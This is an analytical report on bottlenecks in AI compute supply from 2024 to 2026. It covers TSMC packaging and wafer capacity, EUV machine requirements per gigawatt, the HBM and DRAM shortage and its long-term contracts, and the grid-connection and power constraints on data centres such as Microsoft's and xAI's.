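
These shares are the main evidence for Epoch AI's view that the packaging shortage eased during 2025. The four designers' share fell between the first and second quarters of that year. On Epoch AI's straight-line estimate, TSMC's capacity grew by about 19% between those quarters, so the designers would have used almost exactly the same number of wafers in both. If packaging had still been limiting them, they would have used the extra capacity. Either something else had become the limit, which Epoch AI suggests was high-bandwidth memory, or TSMC's capacity grew less smoothly than the straight line assumes.

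The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is also uncertain. Epoch AI runs its model thousands of times with slightly different assumptions, and in a meaningful share of those runs the four designers use more packaging than existed that quarter.

The average also doesn't show differences between products. Epoch AI cites industry reports from mid-2025 that stocks of the older type of CoWoS were building up while CoWoS-L was still in short supply. Packaging may therefore have stopped limiting older chips while it still limited Blackwell, the chip the frontier labs most wanted.

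Epoch AI describes the packaging shortage as the first major bottleneck in its data, but the data only begin in January 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which introduces the dataset, says packaging, memory and logic had all been in tight supply since 2023. Wei's statement that TSMC could supply the wafers but not the packaging is better evidence for 2023 than a market share would be, because AI companies could have had a fairly small share of CoWoS that year and still been badly short of it.

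Packaging was scarce in late 2024, even though the wait for an H100 had fallen to a few months that spring, because other chips also needed CoWoS. As the H100 backlog cleared, Nvidia was preparing to make Blackwell, and Google, Amazon and AMD were ordering packaging for their own accelerators.

### Why logic wafers were easier to get

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers. The four AI designers' share of the world's supply may have been smaller than Epoch AI's announced 11%, because its methodology gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. The lower figures fit better with Epoch AI's estimate that the designers spent $3.1 billion on logic in 2024, which at $17,500 per wafer would buy about 177,000 wafers, or 7% of the 2.5 million produced worldwide.

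With 10% of TSMC's logic wafers, AI designers could have doubled their supply by taking one in nine of everyone else's. But they already used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in 2025, so taking the rest would have increased their packaging supply by only about 15%.

AI chip designers could also afford to pay more for logic. Logic made up only about 13% of their spending on chip components in 2025, so doubling the wafer price would have raised that spending by about 13%. Both points support Epoch AI's view that logic was the weaker constraint.

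However, TSMC plans capacity with its customers two to three years ahead and avoids sudden price increases, rather than auctioning its wafers. In July 2026 Wei said that customers could not survive if TSMC raised its prices four- or fivefold. An AI chip designer that wanted a phone maker's wafers therefore had to order early and commit to paying for them. This probably made logic harder to get at short notice than one would expect from its small share.

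TSMC's pricing also makes wafer prices a poor guide to scarcity. On the January 2026 call, an analyst estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by about 20% in each of the previous two years. Some of that increase came from customers moving to newer, more expensive wafers. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, replied that in recent years higher prices had only covered the company's rising costs.

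By the end of 2025, TSMC no longer had the spare capacity it had in 2023. Its gross margin had risen to 62.3%, from 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023, and Huang gave busier factories as one of the main reasons.

### The move to 3 nanometres

TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips used versions of the 5-nanometre process. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses the 3-nanometre process, as do Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3.

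AI designers were therefore moving to a process with less capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 2.4 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025 and 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, the research firm that surveys GPU rents. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, he calculates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. At the world's late-2025 production rate, a year's output of these wafers would have been enough for about 32 gigawatts, with none left for phones. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Much of that would use older chips, but if it had all been Rubin, it would have taken over 60% of the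 world's 3-nanometre wafers.

Other products needed the same wafers. AI agents do part of their work on ordinary processors (CPUs), which were also moving to the 3-nanometre process. According to Patel, TSMC preferred to give wafers to CPU makers because it expected their business to grow more steadily. Apple's move to the 2-nanometre process would gradually free some 3-nanometre capacity.

TSMC's packaging and wafer capacity were both very tight by October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. In January 2026 Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should leave problems such as electricity to them. The cloud companies had an obvious reason to say this, since they benefit if TSMC builds too many factories at its own expense.

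Wei knew customers could exaggerate. In July he told analysts that each customer gave him an honest forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth" (TSMC, 2026). TSMC therefore checked the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. Because of these checks, TSMC's decision to spend much more on factories is better evidence of a shortage than customers' requests alone.

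TSMC could do little to relieve the shortage within a year, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. It converted some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and got more wafers out of its existing factories. In January TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but Wei said this would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

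The 2026 shortage resulted partly from decisions made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC invested about $30 billion in each of those years, then $40.9 billion in 2025. A factory started in 2023 could have been making wafers by 2026, so investing more in 2023 could have prevented some of the shortage. But TSMC's revenue was falling that year, and few people expected so much demand for AI chips.

In July 2026 TSMC raised its spending budget for the year again, to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with three more 3-nanometre factories planned in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added another in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. That month it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn on the October earnings call.

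### Packaging becomes scarce again

By July 2026 packaging was again one of the main limits. When an analyst asked Wei whether he was worried about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, he said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He said he hoped EMIB-T would succeed, because TSMC could sell more wafers if Intel packaged some of the chips.

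For accelerators, packaging seems to have been in shorter supply than logic wafers that summer. Wei's welcoming of Intel is fairly strong evidence of this, because suppliers rarely welcome a competitor, although he may also have wanted to seem unworried. His reasoning only works if TSMC could supply more logic for accelerators than it could package. TSMC could still have been short of wafers overall, because phone chips and most CPUs need advanced wafers but not CoWoS.

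The capacity estimates are consistent with this, suggesting that CoWoS capacity would grow only 1.4-fold in 2026 after nearly doubling in 2025. Packages were also becoming larger. TSMC was already producing packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and was developing packages nine and fourteen times that area.

### Patel's account of Google's late order

Nvidia increased its share of TSMC's CoWoS output from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Patel attributes the increase to Nvidia anticipating the demand and ordering well before its competitors. Nvidia was also willing to sign non-cancellable orders and may have paid deposits. Google and Amazon committed later, and delays to some of their chips made TSMC less certain that they would need the capacity.

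Patel describes how this affected Google in the second half of 2025. Early in the third quarter, Google raised its TPU orders several times in six weeks, so suddenly that it had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for chips Google had agreed to sell to Anthropic. Then new Gemini models brought a surge of users to Google's own services, and its executives asked TSMC for even more. TSMC replied that it was sold out, though it could perhaps offer 5% to 10% more for 2026, and that any larger increase would have to wait until 2027.

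This account is Patel's own reconstruction from data on wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and he calls it "the narrative I've spun myself". His firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such data, so he benefits if people think he can see inside the supply chain. Neither Google nor TSMC confirms the conversation in the public statements cited here, but TSMC's description of its capacity that autumn is consistent with it.

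Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, to roughly 800,000 chips. This is consistent with Patel's account, because TSMC offered the 5% to 10% on top of what Google had already ordered. Google lost only the extra chips that it could have had by asking sooner. Patel says Google meanwhile filled some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs.

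If he is right, Google could easily have paid for more wafers, but Nvidia and others had already reserved them.

### The lithography needed for one gigawatt

Patel expects the main limit to move further up the supply chain by 2028 or 2029, to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. In one pass, a machine prints one layer of a pattern across a whole wafer.

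Patel works out how many machines it takes to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. Besides the 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, Rubin needs about 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which 20 need EUV:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies around five passes for each of them. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

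75 × 24 hours × 365 days × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. At $300 million to $400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion, equal to about 2.4% of the roughly $50 billion cost of the data centre that depends on them. This overstates their share, because the same machines can make another gigawatt's worth of chips the next year and can stay in use for a decade.

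An input that makes up so little of the total cost can have a very high shadow price. If a lack of EUV machines were all that stopped a company from building the data centre, paying ten times the normal price for them would raise its total bill by only about 22%. But a higher offer would not produce more machines quickly. ASML makes about 70 a year, and each needs a light source from San Diego and lenses from the German company Zeiss, whose own suppliers would also have to expand. According to Patel, these companies remember past slumps and do not believe the largest forecasts for AI.

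ASML has also raised its prices no faster than its machines have improved. Its prices therefore do not reflect how much the machines might be worth to buyers, and ASML has less reason to expand than if they did. Packaging was similar in 2024, when the four AI designers spent only $4 billion on it. But a low cost does not make an input a bottleneck, because data centres depend on thousands of cheap parts and nearly all of them are easy to replace or make in larger numbers.

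Patel also uses this arithmetic to estimate a ceiling for 2030. The industry has 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expects ASML's output to grow to about 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to around 700:

700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts a year

This forecast assumes that every machine is used for AI chips, which Patel acknowledges will not happen. It also leaves out improvements in the machines' speed. Future chips may need more or fewer passes per gigawatt than Rubin, and ASML's output could also change. In July 2026, four months after the interview, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call mentioned that ASML had just announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028.

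The ceiling is also far above what the industry was building in 2026. At Patel's ratio, 20 gigawatts a year would need about 70 machines, roughly a quarter of those already installed. On the same July call, Huang said that TSMC had arranged its equipment orders with suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

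## High-bandwidth memory, 2024 to 2026

As TSMC's packaging shortage eased in 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became harder to get. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of almost every computer and phone, and its manufacturers can use the same factory space to make HBM or ordinary DRAM. AI companies' demand for HBM therefore reduced the supply of ordinary memory, which had raised graphics card prices by late 2026.

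### Why AI chips need so much memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins 8 or 12 DRAM chips, stacks them on a base chip and joins them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have to be in memory while it runs. The accelerator rereads them at every step of the model's output, so its speed often depends more on how fast it can read memory than on how fast it can calculate. Memory also holds the KV cache, a record of the text so far, which grows with the length of the text. An AI agent working through a large codebase can need a very large cache, and each user needs a separate one.

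Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and the newer B300 has 288 GB, according to Epoch AI. A model with 200 billion weights, at one byte each, would need two H200s but would fit on one B300, with 88 GB left for users' caches.

HBM also uses more silicon per gigabyte than other memory. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one compared with DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers. The vertical wires take up room on every chip, and stacking increases waste because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of working, only 89% of stacks would work.

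At three times as much wafer per gigabyte as DDR5, the HBM in one B300 uses enough wafer to make about 860 GB of DDR5, the memory of 54 laptops with 16 GB each. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation of HBM.

### Who bought the HBM in 2025

The share of the world's HBM that went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year the four companies were using nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

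Part of the increase came from the loss of Chinese buyers. In December 2024, Samsung shipped Chinese customers an estimated 7 million HBM stacks worth about $1.4 billion. New US export controls then closed most of that market. Meanwhile, the four US designers moved to chips with more memory, such as the B300 and Google's TPU v7.

The controls probably eased the shortage for the US designers, since memory makers had to find other uses for the capacity that had served China. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The December shipments were probably higher than normal because Chinese companies were stockpiling before the rules took effect. The shipments also averaged only about $200 a stack, so many of the stacks may have been older types that a B300 could not use.

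The controls also make the four designers' share weaker evidence of scarcity, because the loss of Chinese buyers would have raised that share even if HBM had been plentiful.

Epoch AI's spending figures have a similar weakness. The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of their component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. But spending on memory would have risen anyway, because the designers were making more chips and putting more memory in each one.

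The figures support the estimate that these four companies bought most of the supply. They imply that the four spent a little over $30 billion on HBM in 2025, and Micron estimated the whole market that year at about $35 billion.

### What the makers meant by "sold out"

SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Even so, TSMC's packaging seems to have been the tighter limit in 2024.

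HBM makers normally agree sales well before delivery. In March 2025, SK Hynix's president, Kwak Noh-jung, attributed this to the product's high investment costs and long production times. He told shareholders that HBM for 2025 was sold out and that the company would settle 2026 volumes by the middle of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "HBM Volume for Next Year to be Completed*. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reported that by October the company had completed those negotiations with its main customers and that its production of all types of memory was "virtually sold out" through 2026. Micron announced in December 2025 that it had agreed price and volume for all of its 2026 HBM.

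Samsung had also sold all its 2026 HBM by April 2026, and customers were placing early orders for 2027, according to Seok of the Korean news site Digital Today. Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* that Samsung said in October it had sold its 2027 supply at the prices it wanted and was still receiving requests for more.

During 2026 the contracts also became longer and harder to get out of. By July, SK Hynix had signed agreements with more than ten customers, typically for five years, with purchase commitments and deposits, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026). Micron used "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for an agreed amount even if they don't want it. According to S&P Global (2026), in June these contracts guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion of revenue, and customers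 had backed them with $22 billion, including about $18 billion in cash deposits. By the end of September the contracts were worth about $150 billion and the financial backing had reached $32 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's report on Micron's earnings call.

| Date | Company | What it said it had sold | What it had agreed with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | SK Hynix | All HBM for 2025 | Talks on 2026 still under way |
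| October 2025 | SK Hynix | Virtually all memory for 2026 | HBM supply settled with main customers |
| December 2025 | Micron | All HBM for 2026 | Price and volume |
| April 2026 | Samsung | All HBM for 2026 | Full bookings for 2026, early orders for 2027 |
| September 2026 | Micron | Over 75% of all output for 2027 | Customer commitments, with agreements for most HBM |
| October 2026 | SK Hynix | Effectively all DRAM and HBM through 2029 | Contracts for over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
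| October 2026 | Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | Negotiations complete, including price |

SK Hynix's October 2026 statement extends furthest into the future but has the weakest support, because much of the memory the company described as sold had no signed buyer. Its total combined signed contracts with demand that customers were still discussing (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). The company wanted to keep the contracted share at about half and use the rest of its capacity to respond to the market (Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*).

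The company also said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Duplicate or padded orders may have inflated that figure.

Some customers planned to switch from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (Dong, 2026), which mentions media reports that Nvidia was among them. The same number of DRAM chips makes one and a half times as many 8-layer stacks, though each holds less memory. SK Hynix explained that customers were spreading a limited supply of HBM over more accelerators.

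If that explanation is right, those customers expected to have enough logic and packaging for the extra accelerators, and memory was limiting how many they could make. This is better evidence than a full order book, because the buyers were giving up performance. But SK Hynix was answering investors who feared that the change meant lower demand, and shorter stacks also save money when HBM is expensive. TSMC had also said in July that its packaging was limiting customers' growth. Memory and packaging were probably both close to limiting production in 2026, and which one did so first may have varied by chip.

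### The shortage spreads to ordinary memory

HBM made up only about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in October 2025, but it used a much larger share of the company's wafers. If the 20% refers to gigabytes, and each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer, its share was:

(20 × 3) ÷ (20 × 3 + 80) ≈ 43%

SK Hynix acknowledged that month that memory makers' preference for HBM was restricting the supply of general-purpose memory. In the quarter to November 2025, Micron's phone and PC unit shipped less memory, while its unit for large cloud customers shipped more. Almost a year later, the client business was the only part of Micron to ship less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

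HBM was only part of the cause, because AI data centres also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers and flash memory for storage. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that data centres would use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

Micron's DRAM prices rose by about 20% in the quarter to November 2025. Its quarterly revenue then quadrupled, from $13.6 billion to $54.2 billion in the quarter to early September 2026, although it had planned to ship only about 20% more memory in 2026. This suggests its average price roughly tripled in three quarters, though a shift towards more expensive products may explain some of the increase. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported that Micron's gross margin rose from 56.8% to 87% over the same period. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in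 the third quarter of 2026.

Ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM. Micron told investors in September 2026 that much higher HBM prices for 2027 were narrowing the gap in margins between the two, which implies that HBM's margins had been lower. This was probably because Micron had fixed its 2026 HBM prices in 2025, before the steepest increases, while many buyers of ordinary memory paid the current price.

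HBM prices in 2026 therefore understated how scarce memory was. AI companies kept getting HBM because of contracts they had signed earlier, not simply because they outbid phone and PC makers each month. By then, a memory maker could have made more profit that year by moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

The shortage also affected other users of memory. Micron warned in December 2025 that it might hold back some PC shipments, and by November 2026 graphics cards had become much more expensive, according to Hively (2026) in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Traders and large manufacturers were reportedly hoarding memory (CIGI, *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*). Samsung extended its long-term contracts from data-centre operators to makers of phones, cars and networking equipment. Williams (2026) wrote in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that US companies short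 of ordinary DRAM were considering buying it from China.

Memory was therefore less of a fixed limit for AI than HBM's sales figures suggest. Nearly all HBM already went to AI chips, but memory makers still used many wafers for PC and phone memory and could move more of them to AI. This took time because HBM also needs its own stacking and testing equipment. Micron was building a plant for that work in Singapore, but did not expect it to add meaningfully to supply until 2027.

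### Customers' offers to pay for factories

In spring 2026, SK Hynix customers offered to pay for dedicated production lines and EUV machines. A source quoted by Reuters said the company's available capacity was "essentially zero right now", regardless of what anyone offered (The Korea Times, 2026).

SK Hynix did not need the money it was offered. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to return about 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to shareholders for the year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, so the payout would have covered about four or five. Reuters' sources said SK Hynix was wary of the offers because they could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to sell to them more cheaply.

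Memory makers lacked cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where they make chips. Micron said in December 2025 that meeting demand would require more of this space, and that it was taking longer to build worldwide. A customer who paid for an EUV machine in 2026 would have needed cleanroom space to install it. ASML could not quickly make more of these machines, so an extra one for SK Hynix could have meant one fewer for TSMC or another memory maker.

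Micron's building plans show how long new space takes:

| Micron site | Expected date |
|---|---|
| First Idaho factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Second Idaho factory | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| First New York factory | Supply from 2030 |

SK Hynix expected its newest working factory, M15X in Cheongju, South Korea, to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* judged that the company's planned factories in the US and South Korea were unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027.

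More money could still increase memory supply slightly within a year. In December 2025 Micron raised its spending plan for its 2026 financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion, mainly to increase its production of HBM and its newest DRAM during 2026. It was also installing equipment sooner, and brought forward the opening of its first Idaho factory from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027. But it expected to ship only about 20% more memory in 2026, the same growth it forecast for the whole industry.

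Customers' money could have a larger effect from about 2028, by making new factories less risky to build. A memory maker that starts a factory today has to guess what demand will be when the factory opens, and past guesses have often been wrong. Memory booms typically lasted one or two years before a sharp downturn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix forecasts prolonged chip supercycle*. With deposits and take-or-pay contracts, customers bear some of the loss if demand falls. Micron's finance chief said in September 2026 that long-term contracts gave the company enough confidence in demand to spend heavily on new factories. Micron planned to invest about $25 billion in six months, more than its original or revised plan for the whole previous year.

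SK Hynix also said it was basing its expansion on demand confirmed by long-term contracts. It had not turned down deposits or five-year commitments, which gave it much of the security of a customer-funded factory without giving one buyer control of a production line.

### Will the shortage last until 2030?

In September 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected memory to be much scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He said he could not see when supply and demand would balance, even counting the industry's planned cleanrooms. SK Hynix expected the shortage to last through 2030, and Samsung expected it to continue in 2028.

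All three benefit when customers believe this, but they also have technical reasons for their forecasts. New generations of HBM use more wafer per gigabyte, and SK Hynix said it was getting harder to fit more memory on each wafer, so building more factories would not increase supply proportionally. Samsung expected its next two generations of HBM to need larger chips and more layers of wiring.

Independent forecasts were more divided. The research firm IDC (2026) expected shortages in important parts of the market to continue beyond 2027, partly because memory makers were choosing profit over volume. But Hwang (2026), in Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, thought 2028 would probably be the turning point, as new factories began to ramp up. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, Counterpoint forecast that DRAM capacity would grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028,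 with factories opening more than six months earlier than it had expected.

In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory companies' shares had stalled because investors worried about possible oversupply. In September, Howell (2026), in the CSIS analysis *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, named future overcapacity among the concerns that the shortage raised.

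These forecasts differ partly because nobody knows how much of the unmet demand is real. If customers actually wanted twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could make, a 50% increase in capacity would still leave them short. A glut in 2028 would be much more likely if they had placed the same orders with several suppliers, or if AI spending slowed. Counterpoint warned of such double ordering for servers. SK Hynix assumed in its outlook that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027.

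SK Hynix was preparing for the possibility that it was wrong. It planned to put up the outer structures of its new factories early, but open the cleanrooms in phases and install equipment only as demand required. This would let it respond faster if the shortage continued and stop before the most expensive stage if it ended. Micron's customers with take-or-pay contracts had less flexibility. If there were a glut in 2028, they would still owe Micron for memory they might no longer need.

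## Electricity and data-centre space, 2024 to 2026

In 2025, while memory was becoming scarce, Microsoft reported that it had chips but nowhere to plug them in.

### What Microsoft was short of

In 2023 Microsoft had seemed short of GPUs, and even its own staff had to queue for them. But its standard risk warning to investors listed GPUs alongside land, energy and networking supplies as things its data centres depended on.

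In January 2025, after Azure's growth came in at the bottom of Microsoft's forecast range, chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts that the company had been short of power and space, DatacenterDynamics reported. She said Microsoft had therefore shifted its spending towards land and buildings.

In October 2025 Hood extended the same explanation to the past few years, saying that Microsoft had been short of space or power for GPUs, not of GPUs themselves (earnings-call transcript, Microsoft, 2025). If so, chips were not Microsoft's main problem even in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the queues. She may have been speaking loosely about a change that came in 2024. She was also answering an analyst who had asked whether AI was a bubble, and spending on buildings that last 15 to 20 years is easier to defend than spending on chips that soon go out of date. The large sums Microsoft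 paid neoclouds for GPUs in 2024 are consistent with a shortage of either chips or powered space, because a rented GPU comes already installed in a powered building.

Hood said on the same call that she had thought supply would catch up with demand by then, but now expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. She couldn't say how large the lost sales were, but told analysts that revenue could have been higher with more capacity, according to CIO Dive. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that demand still exceeded supply, even though it had opened 31 data centres and added about a gigawatt of capacity in three months.

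Microsoft was not short of money. In the quarter to September 2025, its operations brought in $45.1 billion in cash, and it paid out $10.7 billion to shareholders.

### The chips Microsoft couldn't plug in

On 31 October, two days after the call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared on a podcast with Sam Altman. According to Tom's Hardware, the host asked whether they agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a compute glut in the next two or three years. Nadella replied that the biggest problem was power, and that a company without enough of it could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". TechRadar quotes him as adding that his current problem was a shortage of "warm shells", not chips.

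A warm shell, or powered shell, is a finished data-centre building with electricity and cooling, ready for servers. Nadella also said the difficulty was getting buildings finished fast enough close to power. Microsoft could have lacked a powered shell because a utility had not connected the site, the builders were late, or Microsoft had ordered the building too late. His remark therefore doesn't show that the United States was running out of electricity.

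There is a good case for blaming the shortage on late planning. According to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. For a building it needed in October 2025, Microsoft therefore probably should have placed the order two or three years earlier, when ChatGPT was new or not yet released.

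Analysts also reported in early 2025 that Microsoft had dropped some of its data-centre leases. Dropping them contributed to Microsoft's shortage if any of the buildings would have been ready by October, but they may have been due to open later, or in places where Microsoft did not need them. By the autumn, Microsoft had taken on $11.1 billion of new finance leases in one quarter, mostly for large data-centre sites.

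Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, and it is normal to have some waiting to be installed. Microsoft spent roughly $17 billion that quarter on GPUs, CPUs and other short-lived equipment. If every delivery took a month to install, almost $6 billion worth would be waiting at any time, even with plenty of buildings. Over the year to June 2026, Microsoft cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. Some of that improvement came from better procedures, so at least part of the waiting in 2025 was probably not caused by a shortage of electricity.

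In the spring of 2026, customers quickly bought the capacity that Microsoft managed to open early. This is good evidence that a lack of working chips was limiting Azure's sales, whatever was keeping the chips from working.

Microsoft's spending suggests that its shortage of buildings was easing by mid-2026. Short-lived equipment rose from about half of its capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 to about two-thirds in the quarter to June 2026, while new finance leases fell to $5.6 billion. Some of the shift came from higher prices for server components.

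### How a site gets its grid connection

A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, and supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly at every moment. Before a utility connects a large user or a new power plant, someone has to work out what it would do to the rest of the network. This process is called grid interconnection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a magazine article that blames interconnection for much of the delay, describes roughly the same steps on every major US grid:

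1. The developer applies and joins a queue, which is first come, first served and costs little to enter.
2. The grid operator models the network at peak demand with the new project added. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it.
3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
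4. The operator works out how to make the physical connection and gives the developer a second quote.
5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

One developer's withdrawal can invalidate the studies of other developers' projects. For example, if the first project in the queue needs a new power line, the operator assumes that the line will exist when it studies the second project. If the first developer drops out, nobody builds the line, and the operator may have to study the second project again. One wind farm was already running when this process raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now study projects in groups to reduce the disruption from each withdrawal.

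Withdrawals are common because applying is cheap. Developers apply for sites they may never build on, or in several places for the same project. Pandey and colleagues found that AEP Ohio, a utility, had requests for 35 gigawatts in mid-2024, and that the developers behind 68% of those requests did not control the land.

A developer normally can't pay to move up the queue for a grid connection. One with a $40 billion project and a tenant waiting can be stuck for years behind another with a small project and no customers. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, which would let developers show how much an early connection is worth to them. Without an auction, they can show this only by spending money on ways to avoid the queue.

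Developers still have to wait after signing the agreement, because the upgrades need equipment that is also scarce. Transformers that took 24 to 30 months before the AI boom now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) gives three to four years for the type that power plants use. It also describes utilities that promise a data centre 500 megawatts in 2027 and later move the date to 2029. The utility often pays no penalty, even when the developer has put up large deposits, and a developer that borrowed to build still has to pay interest.

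### Separate queues for power plants and data centres

Data centres use electricity rather than supply it, so they wait for grid connections in a different queue from power plants. The most widely used figure for grid delays covers only power plants, whose median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Figures for large users are less complete. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for a grid connection can be as long as seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. In Texas, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were seeking connections in October 2025, on a grid whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues reported that Texas had approved just over one gigawatt in the previous 12 months. However, seven years is the longest wait in the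 largest market, and many of the Texas projects are probably speculative.

A slow queue for power plants can still hold up data centres, because a grid has to have enough generation before it can take on a large new user. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues measure what is left over, which they call headroom:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

Accredited supply is the power a grid can count on when it is under the most strain. A solar farm adds little to it, because the greatest strain often comes near or after sunset. The United States is adding more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, but its accredited supply from all sources is growing by only about 15 gigawatts a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect new data centres to need 21 gigawatts in 2026, and factories and homes also need some of the new supply.

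The shortage is already visible in PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and south to North Carolina. At its auction for 2027–28, PJM secured 134.5 gigawatts of accredited supply but needed about 141 to cover peak demand and its reserve, so its headroom was about −6.5 gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect national headroom to turn negative by 2027.

Getting power plants through the queue faster might help less than the 55-month figure suggests. In PJM, projects totalling about 57 gigawatts have finished their studies and have an interconnection agreement or an offer of one. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects after signing, mostly because of permits, supply delays or financing.

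### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, without waiting for a full grid connection. Latitude Media reports that it began operating in mid-2024 with 8 megawatts from the grid and a dozen or so gas turbines on the site. xAI brought this 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so the grid connection could have supplied only about 6% of its power.

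xAI rented turbines because new ones would have taken much longer than 122 days to arrive. Some were 16-megawatt units, small enough to travel by ordinary truck and ready to run within weeks. xAI also brought in 34 truck-mounted gas engines. A training cluster's power demand can change by megawatts in less than a second, so xAI added large Tesla batteries to smooth out the changes.

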